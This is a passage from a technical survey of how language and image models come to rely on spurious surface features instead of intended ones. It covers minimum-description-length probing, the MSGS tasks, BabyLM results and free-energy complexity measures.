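Probe accuracy is a poor measure of extractability, because a probe with enough data can learn almost anything. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed this with ELMo, a pretrained language model older than BERT. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations and another to predict a tag assigned at random but fixed for each word. On activations from ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the parts of speech (93.7%).

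Their alternative is to count the bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs. If sender and receiver share a classifier, a label to which the classifier gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with a probability of 99% costs 0.015 bits, a coin flip costs one bit, and a label that the classifier thought had a 1% chance costs 6.6 bits. The receiver has no classifier at the start, so the two build one along the way:

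1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at full price, which is one bit per label for a yes-or-no feature.
2. Both sides train the same classifier on that block.
3. The sender uses the classifier to encode the next block, and both sides then train a new classifier on everything sent so far.
4. They repeat this to the end of the dataset and add up the bits.

For $n$ examples with $K$ possible labels and block boundaries $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

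$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the classifier trained on the first $t_i$ examples. This total is the description length, and a low one means that a feature is easy to extract. The table works through a made-up case with 800 labels and two yes-or-no features. The classifier ends up giving the right label 99% probability for both features, but it gets there after 200 examples for the easy one and after 400 for the hard one.

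| Labels sent | Easy feature: probability of right label | Bits | Hard feature: probability of right label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no classifier yet | 100 | no classifier yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 90% | 15 | 50% | 100 |
| 201–400 | 99% | 3 | 60% | 147 |
| 401–800 | 99% | 6 | 99% | 6 |
| **Total** | | **124** | | **353** |

The final classifiers are equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't distinguish the two features. As expected, the real part-of-speech tags took fewer bits than the random tags on ELMo's lowest layer (173,000 versus 302,000).

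Lovering and colleagues made one change to Voita and Titov's method. Instead of training a small probe on frozen activations, they let all of the model's weights change at every step, as in fine-tuning. Their first block is 0.1% of the data, and the training set roughly doubles with each block after that.

They sort examples by whether the spurious feature $s$ and the intended feature $t$ are present. The label is positive exactly when $t$ is present, so a counterexample is an example with $s$ but not $t$. MDL($s$) is the spurious feature's description length, measured with a classifier that has to separate counterexamples from examples with neither feature. MDL($t$) is the same quantity for the intended feature. The ratio MDL($s$)/MDL($t$) is the relative extractability of the intended feature, and it exceeds 1 when the intended feature is easier to extract than the spurious one.

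### A synthetic task with four intended features

In the first experiment, Lovering and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, without pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. They always used the presence of the number 2 as the spurious feature but varied the intended feature. The table gives the description lengths, in thousands of bits, for 200,000 sequences. The example sequences are shortened.

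| Intended feature | Example | MDL($s$) | MDL($t$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 5 5 11 12 2 | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 11 12 3 3 2 | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 7 2 11 12 7 | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier would take 200,000 bits. For two of these features, sending them with the network's predictions takes even more, because the network overfits the small early blocks and its confident wrong predictions on the next block add many bits.

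Each training set started with 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them with counterexamples. At a rate of 0.1%, the rule "a 2 means yes" is right for 99.9% of the training data. MNLI has a similar rate of counterexamples, between 0.07% and 0.19% depending on the count of fully overlapping pairs.

When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the network reached zero error with 200 counterexamples, a rate of 0.1%. When the intended feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept relying on the presence of a 2 even when a large share of the training data contradicted that rule. All the networks eventually recognised positive sequences that contained a 2, but in the hard cases they failed on positive sequences without one.

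These cases are too extreme to show whether the number of counterexamples needed changes gradually with the ratio. The presence of a 1 is about as easy to detect as the presence of a 2, and the next easiest intended feature takes about 600 times as many bits.

### Twenty pairs of features in English sentences

For intermediate cases, Lovering and colleagues had pretrained language models judge whether English sentences are grammatical. They wrote templates for three rules of English and paired each rule with spurious cues.

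| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Sentence with both | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb agrees with its subject | The noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| A word like "ever" falls within the scope of a negation | The sentence contains a negation | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
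| A verb lacks its object only where a word like "what" stands in for it | The main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

Variants of these templates, with other cues such as sentence length, gave 20 pairs of features. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, and the counterexample rates were the same as before. For each pair, they recorded the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect, with an F-score (a measure that combines precision and recall) above 0.99, and then computed the rank correlation between that rate and extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that pairs with higher extractability always needed fewer counterexamples.

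| Model | MDL($t$) alone | MDL($s$) alone | MDL($s$)/MDL($t$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with pretrained word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The ratio predicts the evidence needed in all five models, but for BERT and especially RoBERTa, most of its predictive power comes from the spurious feature. The templates may explain this. Across the 20 pairs, the description length of the spurious feature varied by a factor of 15 or more in every model, while that of the intended feature varied by a factor of less than ten, so differences between intended features had less chance to matter. In the sentences with missing objects, for example, detecting whether all the nouns were singular required at least nine times as many bits as detecting sentence length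 in every model. The same grammatical rule can therefore compete with a spurious feature that is easy to detect in one dataset and hard to detect in another.

The differences between models are less reliable than the overall pattern. When Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with the area under the validation loss curve, BERT's correlation weakened to −0.64, T5's strengthened to −0.81, and the recurrent network's disappeared (0.02). The recurrent network could learn the intended feature in isolation in only 11 of the 20 pairs. Lovering and colleagues also correlated relative extractability with the average F-score over all counterexample rates, and this correlation was higher for GPT-2 (0.73) than for T5 (0.57). T5 needed more counterexamples than the other pretrained models, possibly because the researchers fine-tuned it with a classification layer, whereas its pretraining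 taught it to answer in text.

### Pairs that need no counterexamples

For some of the 20 pairs, the models needed no counterexamples. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, they learned the grammatical rule from data in which the two features always occurred together. Those data did not favor the rule over the spurious feature, so the preference must have come from the pretrained model.

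This qualifies Tu and colleagues' conclusion from HANS that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from their training data. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, models did handle a missing pattern when pretraining had made the intended feature easier to extract than the spurious one. The natural explanation for the HANS result is that word overlap is far easier to extract than sentence structure, but this is an inference, because Lovering and colleagues did not measure the relative ease of extracting the features in MNLI.

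They suggest that pretraining has encoded a feature well enough only when the model can extract it as easily as the surface properties of the text. By that standard, a probe that finds semantic roles in BERT with 90% accuracy is weak evidence that BERT encodes them well enough. They also warn that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that was too hard to extract beforehand, because an easier feature can hide it. At about the same time, *Learning Which Features Matter* studied how much pretraining text a model needs before it can extract a linguistic feature as easily as a surface one.

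Detecting fake news is close to the opposite extreme. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used collection of news articles in which no publisher has both true and false articles. A classifier can fit the labels by recognising each publisher's style, and nothing in the data distinguishes that rule from one based on the facts. A pretrained transformer ranked articles from this collection almost perfectly, but when publisher style stopped predicting the label, it lost 2.5 times as much average precision as a linear model that only counted words. The paper argues that style is far easier to extract than factual accuracy, and that a more capable model only fits style more exactly. The pretrained model was also much larger than the linear one, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining and size.

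### Limits of the correlation

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. The direct test would be to make a feature more extractable and see whether the model then needs fewer counterexamples. They suggest first training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, which might make syntactic features easier to extract.

A further complication is that they measured MDL($t$) indirectly. Ideally the classifier would separate sentences with only the intended feature from sentences with neither. Such sentences are hard to generate for these templates, so they had it separate counterexamples from sentences with both features. They checked this indirect estimate on the number sequences, where both measurements are possible. It put the four features in the same order as the direct measurement but was lower for each one, by about a third for the match between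 first and last numbers (398,000 bits against 607,000).

The indirect estimate also uses the two kinds of sentence that a model must tell apart to stop relying on the cue. The measure's similarity to fine-tuning can't be the main reason it predicts fine-tuning results, because MDL($s$) accounts for most of the correlation and MDL($t$) alone is the weakest predictor for four of the five models.

A more serious gap is that no training or test sentence had the intended feature without the cue. A model that answered "grammatical" only when both were present would fit every training set perfectly, even those with many counterexamples, and would pass the tests. An F-score above 0.99 therefore shows that a model does not treat the cue as sufficient, but not that it ignores the cue. The synthetic experiment did test for this, and networks failed when the intended feature was hard.

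The experiments are also simpler than ordinary fine-tuning. Each task has one spurious and one intended feature, while MNLI has at least two spurious features, word overlap and negation. At a rate of 0.1%, a training set of 2,000 sentences has only two counterexamples. Only seven rates are possible, so many of the 20 pairs tie. Every model learned from labelled examples, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

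### Features that are easy before any training

Extractability also depends on a model's architecture. The recurrent network in the synthetic task was not pretrained, but its architecture made some features hundreds of times easier to extract than others. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) had already found something similar in image networks. They generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colors and trained linear decoders on the activations of networks with random weights. In both architectures they tried, color was easiest to decode, then shape, then texture.

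They then trained networks on labels that two features predicted equally well. The networks represented color more strongly than shape and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as before training. In some cases, the weaker feature became harder to decode than it had been before training. Training can thus make a feature less accessible even if it predicts every label, when an easier feature predicts the labels equally well.

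A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that is more reliable. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 zeros and ones as inputs. A single linear layer could read the easy feature from one half of the string, while the hard feature, in the other half, required a nonlinear computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. A five-layer network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

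In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated predictivity, which is how often a feature gives the right label, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Unlike Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability, they set availability directly by scaling up one feature in the input. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. That classifier also gives an imperfect feature some weight.

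When two features were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear units. The result also held for images containing a circle and a square, where availability was the area each shape covered. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on a shape with four times the area of the other, even when the larger shape was less predictive.

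Their mathematical analysis covers a very wide network with one hidden layer. If feature $i$ has amplification $a_i$ and predictivity $\rho_i$, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification. For a network with ReLU units, the most common nonlinear unit, the more influential feature is the one with the larger product

$$a_i\,\mu_i, \qquad \text{where } \rho_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\mu_i/\sqrt{2}\right)\right).$$

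A feature with 90% predictivity has $\mu = 1.28$, and one with 80% has $\mu = 0.84$. By this formula, the 80% feature outweighs the 90% feature once its amplification is more than 1.5 times as large. The result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, and it depends on several approximations. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, which suggests that small changes in amplification have a faint effect. The bias in the experiments on deeper networks is better evidence that the effect matters.

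On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background more predictive. As they did so, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the birds larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's color all raised that accuracy. These changes also affected networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so pretraining had not removed the advantage of a large, colorful background.

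### A test with and without pretraining

In one experiment, pretraining did reverse which feature was more available. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measured availability with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns of outputs over the training set, and in the simplest case the error along each one shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue, $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the training time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. The availability of a set of labels $g$ is

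$$A(g) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}} \left\langle v_i, \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right\rangle^2,$$

which is high when $g$ lines up with the patterns the network learns fastest.

Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on photographs of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs are dark. They trained it once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet, then compared the true labels with "shortcut labels", which count only dark cats as cats. Without pretraining, the shortcut labels were more available both early and late in training, and the network's predictions on test images followed them. The true labels were more available throughout training in the pretrained network, and its predictions depended more on them. Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to the cats and dogs in ImageNet, from which the pretrained network had already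 learned to recognise the animals.

Pretraining had no such effect on two other datasets. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women, the shortcut labels stayed more available in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so having the right categories in the pretraining data can't be enough to produce the effect. But the differences in availability were small. On Waterbirds, the gap with the usual training loss had an average of 0.015 over five runs and a spread of 0.045. With two other losses, it was about 0.018 with a spread below 0.01.

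The availability measure also has problems. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels for the photographs by looking at what a trained network predicted for each group of images, so those labels would be expected to fit the network's predictions. Availability can also miss a shortcut that the network learns late. When they shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from random weights, it first classified every image as a landbird, because most of them were. Labels based only on the background looked less available than the true labels, although the network's final predictions were closer to the background labels. The cat and dog result is still the most direct evidence here that pretraining can change which feature is easier to learn, but it comes from one dataset and one small network.

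### Spurious features that stay extractable

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that the harder a training method pushed a language model towards unbiased predictions, the more of the bias they could extract from its internal representations. If extractability before fine-tuning predicts what a model will use, one might instead expect a spurious feature to become harder to extract once a model stops using it.

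Joshi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing irrelevant features from features that a correct answer depends on. A model has to represent the "not" in "not good" to understand the phrase, so a probe can find it, but the model doesn't need an irrelevant feature once that feature stops predicting the label. They tested this in MNLI by comparing word overlap with an irrelevant feature they had added, a pair of exclamation marks that usually appeared with the neutral label. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large normally and with three methods that weaken the link between feature and label. The table shows compression, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a classifier divided by the description length. Higher values mean a feature is easier to extract.

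| Training method | Word overlap | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balancing the data by leaving examples out | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Overlap stayed as extractable as before or became slightly more so. Exclamation marks became much harder to extract after balancing, but the other two methods barely changed how extractable they were, so the contrast with overlap is clear only for balanced data. A synthetic version of the test gave a clearer result. When the right answer depended on whether a 2 was present, the 2 stayed easy to extract however weakly it correlated with the label, but when the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to extract as the correlation weakened.

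Joshi and colleagues also tried to remove each feature from the model's representations by repeatedly deleting whatever a linear classifier could use to detect it. Removing information about exclamation marks did little harm. After about 300 rounds, the method had removed most of the information about word overlap, and accuracy fell sharply on the examples that the overlap rule gets wrong. This happened because the model has to identify which words the two sentences share before it can work out how their roles differ.

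## How much pretraining it takes to prefer the deeper feature

A language model needs much more pretraining text to prefer a linguistic feature over a surface feature than to represent the linguistic feature. A group at New York University measured this gap in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia articles and self-published e-books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

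### The MSGS tasks

MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set) is a collection of yes-or-no classification tasks in which two rules fit the training data equally well, one based on a linguistic feature and the other on a surface feature. Pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features gives 20 tasks.

The linguistic features are whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, whether it has an adjective, whether its main verb ends in "-ing", and whether it uses the control construction. "Sue is eager to sleep" uses the control construction because "eager" describes Sue, whereas "likely" in "Sue is likely to sleep" describes the sleeping. The surface features are whether the sentence starts with "the", whether it contains "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether the sentence is longer than a set number of words, and whether it is in title case.

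One task pairs the "-ing" feature with the presence of "the":

| Used for | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | Negative |
| Counterexample | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | Yes | No | Positive |
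| Counterexample | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | No | Yes | Negative |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | Positive |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | Negative |

Every sentence here contains a verb in "-ing", so a model that follows the linguistic rule has to identify the main verb. The test sentences are structured differently from the training sentences, so memorising a template doesn't help.

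The group's linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the correct labels on the test sentences:

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the correct positive and negative answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the wrong ones. The surface rule gives the wrong answer on every test sentence, so a model that always follows it scores −1. A model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one with no consistent preference scores about 0. If a model is equally accurate on both labels, the score is twice its accuracy minus one, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to 75% accuracy.

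Each training set had 10,000 sentences. The group ran every task with no counterexamples, then with counterexamples replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data.

### What the models represent and what they prefer

A model can't prefer a feature it doesn't represent, so the group also fine-tuned every model on nine control tasks in which a single feature determines the label. Most models did almost perfectly on most of these tasks, including the linguistic ones, except that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the syntactic control construction. The main results exclude any model whose correlation on the relevant control task was below 0.7.

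They also dropped several candidate features at the start because the models didn't encode them. Only the public RoBERTa, for example, could learn to spot sentences that contain a pair of antonyms. The finding that models represent linguistic features early therefore applies to fairly simple features.

Preference came much later. The table shows how many counterexamples it took, across all 20 tasks, before the linguistic rule began to win.

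| Pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at the switch | Number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | No full switch, even at 1% | More than 100 |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion words | Partway through the switch at 0% | 0 to 10 |

Without counterexamples, all 12 of the group's own models mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa often followed the linguistic rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. In Bayesian terms, each counterexample is evidence against the surface rule, and pretraining reduces how much evidence a model needs to abandon it.

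The share of MNLI examples that contradict the overlap rule is close to the share at which the billion-word models switched to the deeper feature. BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion words and still fails on HANS. But inference also depends on word meaning and knowledge of the world, and the group expects models to need more text before they prefer such features.

How much pretraining a model needs also depends on the surface feature. Title case was the hardest to displace. When it competed with irregular verbs, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1% counterexamples to switch to the verb rule, while the public RoBERTa needed 0.1%. The presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" had less influence, and the public model usually ignored the presence of "the" even when it predicted every training label. Sentence length had little influence on any model, and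 most chose the linguistic rule over it without any counterexamples. Title case is probably easier to extract than length, since it changes almost every word of a sentence while length has to be counted.

The models differed in more than the amount of pretraining data. The 1-million-word models had 45 million parameters and the others 125 million, so their failure to switch may be partly due to their smaller size. The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words also added news and web text, and the evidence for it comes from a single public model.

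### Sentence structure against word order

Many spurious heuristics in language are rules about word order that happen to agree with rules about sentence structure. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, tested whether BERT prefers the structural kind. For each of four tasks, they fine-tuned BERT large 20 times on sentences that fit both kinds of rule, with different starting weights in the output layer each time.

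In the first task, BERT had to tell "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" from "Is the man who going has seen the cat?" A model could learn either that the main clause's auxiliary verb moves to the front or that the last auxiliary in the sentence does. The test sentences had the relative clause at the end, so a model using the last-auxiliary rule would wrongly accept "Is the man has seen the cat who going?" All 20 copies of BERT labelled both sentences correctly in more than 99% of the test pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

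BERT also preferred the structural rule for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". The median copy got over 92% of pairs right, although some got only about half. The third task was to say whether the verb in an embedded clause is in the past tense. This isn't a rule of English grammar, so BERT had no reason to learn it in pretraining, but the median copy still scored over 99%.

BERT failed on the fourth task, which was about words like "any" that need a negation in the right place, with a median score of about 0%. Six of the 20 copies sorted the sentences by whether "any" came near the end. This could be a word-order rule or a structural one, because the end of those sentences was also the main clause. People often misjudge such sentences at first reading too.

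Some unnoticed surface rule could have produced the three successes. Warstadt and Bowman estimate the chance of that at about 5%, assuming a surface rule would match the structural one in a quarter of tasks. The one-quarter figure is a guess, and the four tasks are not really independent, since all use sentences with a relative clause. More importantly, Warstadt and Bowman did not compare BERT with a version that had no pretraining.

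In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) made that comparison on a harder task, in which the model writes the new sentence itself. They used 100,000 examples to train models to turn English statements into questions and active sentences into passives. In the transformed examples, the auxiliary moved to form a question was always the first one in the statement, and the noun moved to form a passive was always the second one in the active sentence. In the test sentences, a relative clause or prepositional phrase followed the subject, so these word-order rules picked the wrong word.

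| Model | Pretrained | Questions: right auxiliary moved | Passives: right noun moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | No | 11% | 5% |
| One-layer Transformer | No | 7% | 4% |
| T5 | Yes | 87% | 100% |
| BART | Yes | 96% | 100% |
| mT5 (multilingual T5) | Yes | 99% | 100% |
| mBART (multilingual BART) | Yes | 59% | 80% |

When the untrained models chose wrongly, they nearly always followed the word-order rule. The pretrained models are much larger, so Mueller and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of them with randomised weights. The best English accuracy any copy reached in up to 500 epochs was 50% on questions and 30% on passives, so size alone didn't produce the preference for the deeper feature.

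Pretraining text might have contained direct evidence against the word-order rule, in the form of statements with a relative clause on the subject, each next to its matching question. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's corpus and found 13 statements next to matching questions, none of which ruled out the word-order rule. They estimate that mT5's whole English corpus contained about two examples that ruled it out.

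Ordinary questions could still have helped. A model that has read many questions with relative clauses may pick the output that looks most like normal English. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, because the pretrained models often write ungrammatical sentences, for example by copying the correct auxiliary to the front and leaving the original in place.

Other kinds of sentence can also teach the structural rule. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small Transformers from random weights on questions that fit both the structural rule and the word-order rule, mixed with other sentences. Some of these had a clause embedded in the middle, which pushes a model towards the structural rule, and others had clauses added at the end, which pushes it towards word order. Test performance was bimodal across runs, so a moderate average preference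 can come from a mixture of runs that learned different rules.

A preference for structure learned from one language does not transfer well to another. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models the size of GPT-2 small on 50 million tokens (words or word pieces) of one language. Half of the sentences supported structural agreement between subject and verb. They then continued training on English text without such sentences and tested whether the models preferred "Dogs on the donkey play" to "Dogs on the donkey plays".

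Accuracy was higher than in models that never saw such sentences, by 5.5 points when the first language was also English, 1.7 for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. Even the English models reached only 61%, where guessing would give 50%. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the second-stage English a completely separate set of token IDs, the transfer failed, even though the language was the same. The models had apparently tied the preference to particular words and learned little about sentence structure in general.

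### Simpler text teaches the preference sooner

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) used the question and passive tasks to find out which kinds of pretraining text produce the structural preference. They pretrained small T5-like models on transcribed speech to children, Simple Wikipedia (which has a limited vocabulary and simpler sentences), ordinary Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web text. Picking between the two auxiliaries at random would score 50% on the questions, and the number of words of pretraining text needed to beat that score varied greatly between corpora.

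| Pretraining text | Words needed to pass 50% on questions |
|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million |
| Simple Wikipedia | 100 million |
| Web text | 100 million |
| Wikipedia | 1 billion |

The best model pretrained on 5 million words of speech to children moved the right auxiliary 73% of the time. The same architecture scored 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia. Passives were much easier, and most models did well on them. Mueller and Linzen suggest that with a smaller vocabulary, each word appears in more contexts, and that the structure of short sentences is more obvious, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

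Adding the speech to a larger corpus didn't help. Accuracy fell from 27% to 20% with 100 million words of Wikipedia and from 67% to 60% with the same amount of web text. Mueller and Linzen think that pretraining on the simple text first and the larger corpus afterwards might work better.

They also compared public T5 models, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. For the same increase in parameters, adding layers improved accuracy on the structural test almost three times as much as widening the feed-forward blocks and more than five times as much as enlarging the internal vectors. One explanation is that a model builds larger phrases from layer to layer, so it needs enough layers to represent a deeply nested sentence.

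The advantage of speech to children may be limited to certain tests. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on such speech did worse in most cases than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. That study measured syntactic ability, not which rule a model adopts after ambiguous fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly contradict the advantage found here. Speech to children also contains many questions, which may help with question formation in particular. But that can't explain why Simple Wikipedia beat ordinary Wikipedia, so simplicity probably helps too.

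Five million words is far fewer than the billions that models seemed to need on MSGS, but the tests differ in how easy the wrong rule is to learn. To apply "move the first auxiliary", a model has to find the auxiliaries, whereas title case is visible in almost every word. Also, a model that chooses correctly 73% of the time doesn't reliably prefer the deeper feature.

### MSGS in the BabyLM challenge

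Researchers have since used MSGS to test models pretrained on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 competition in which teams pretrained models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, about 56% of them from transcribed or scripted speech. Two weeks before results were due, the organisers announced a reduced version of MSGS as a surprise test.

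The BabyLM scores average five unambiguous control tasks with six ambiguous ones, as *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) explains, so they are not linguistic bias scores. Small models do well on the controls, and *Mini Minds* (2023) reports correlations above 0.9 on nearly all of them. A model with perfect scores on the controls and no preference on the ambiguous tasks would score 5/11, or 0.45. ELC-BERT, the winning model, scored 0.47 after pretraining on 100 million words, while Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, scored 0.26. This gap doesn't by itself show that small models have overtaken large ones. The last column below gives the average on the six ambiguous tasks that each published score implies, assuming perfect scores on the controls.

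| Model | Pretraining text | Published score | Implied score on ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| RoBERTa base | About 30 billion words | 0.24 | −0.39 |
| OPT-125M | 100 million words | 0.13 | −0.60 |
| BootBERT | 100 million words | 0.28 | −0.32 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words, recombined 40 times | 0.58 | 0.23 |

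If the controls averaged 0.9, the implied scores would be about 0.08 higher. Either way, both large models favor the surface rule, and ELC-BERT has almost no preference. Llama 2 was trained on dozens of times as much text as RoBERTa base and scored about the same, so the trend from 1 million to 30 billion words doesn't seem to continue, at least on these six tasks.

Even the small models' modest scores may be too high. Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, points out that the BabyLM software chooses the best version of a model using the same examples it scores on. On MSGS, those examples favour the linguistic rule, so this step favours runs that happened to adopt it. Samuel fine-tuned without that step, using three learning rates and five random seeds, and scored only the six ambiguous tasks. His own BootBERT got −0.68, well below the −0.32 implied by its competition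 score. All ten models he tested, pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words, averaged between −0.43 and −0.77.

Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the challenge, conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalizations from human-scale data. This fits the results of another BabyLM test, in which the model must give the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. ELC-BERT scored 85% and Llama 2 scored 84%. But that test measures what a model knows about grammar before fine-tuning, and Samuel's results suggest that models of this size still prefer surface rules when the fine-tuning data allow them.

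Corpus size may also be the wrong measure of pretraining. ELC-BERT was trained on its 100 million words for more than 450 passes, so it saw about as many samples as BERT. The Contextualizer, the only model in the table with a clearly positive implied score, was trained on pieces of its corpus joined in new combinations, which gave it as many samples as a 4-billion-word corpus would. According to Warstadt and colleagues, this worked better than repeating the original samples 40 times, so seeing the same words in new contexts may provide part of the benefit of more text.

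## What it means for pretraining to make a solution cheaper

Models pretrained on more text need fewer counterexamples to switch from a surface rule to a linguistic one. A natural explanation is that pretraining makes the linguistic rule cheaper to reach, but testing this requires a definition of "cheaper". One definition from Bayesian statistics is lower free energy, a score that combines how poorly a solution fits the data with how complex it is.

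### Misfit and complexity

Many settings of a network's weights produce nearly the same behavior, so a solution such as "answer by word overlap" occupies a whole region in the space of possible weights. To score a region $U$, Bayesian statistics starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, the plausibility of each setting $w$ before any data. It then weights each setting by how well it predicts the $n$ training labels:

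$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw, \qquad F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$$

Here $L_n(w)$ is the average training loss and $F_n(U)$ is the free energy. Of two regions, the one with the lower free energy is the more probable after the data. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use an approximation that holds near a solution when $n$ is large:

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

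The first term, the misfit, is the same sum as a description length but with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat instead of the bit. A correct label with a 50% probability adds 0.7 nats, and one with a 5% probability adds 3.

The second term is the complexity, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The weight settings near the solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. For the two-weight loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, $\lambda$ is 1, and halving $\epsilon$ halves the volume. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, $\lambda$ is 1/4, and halving $\epsilon$ removes only 16% of the volume. A solution with a low $\lambda$ is simple in the sense that many nearby settings work about as well.

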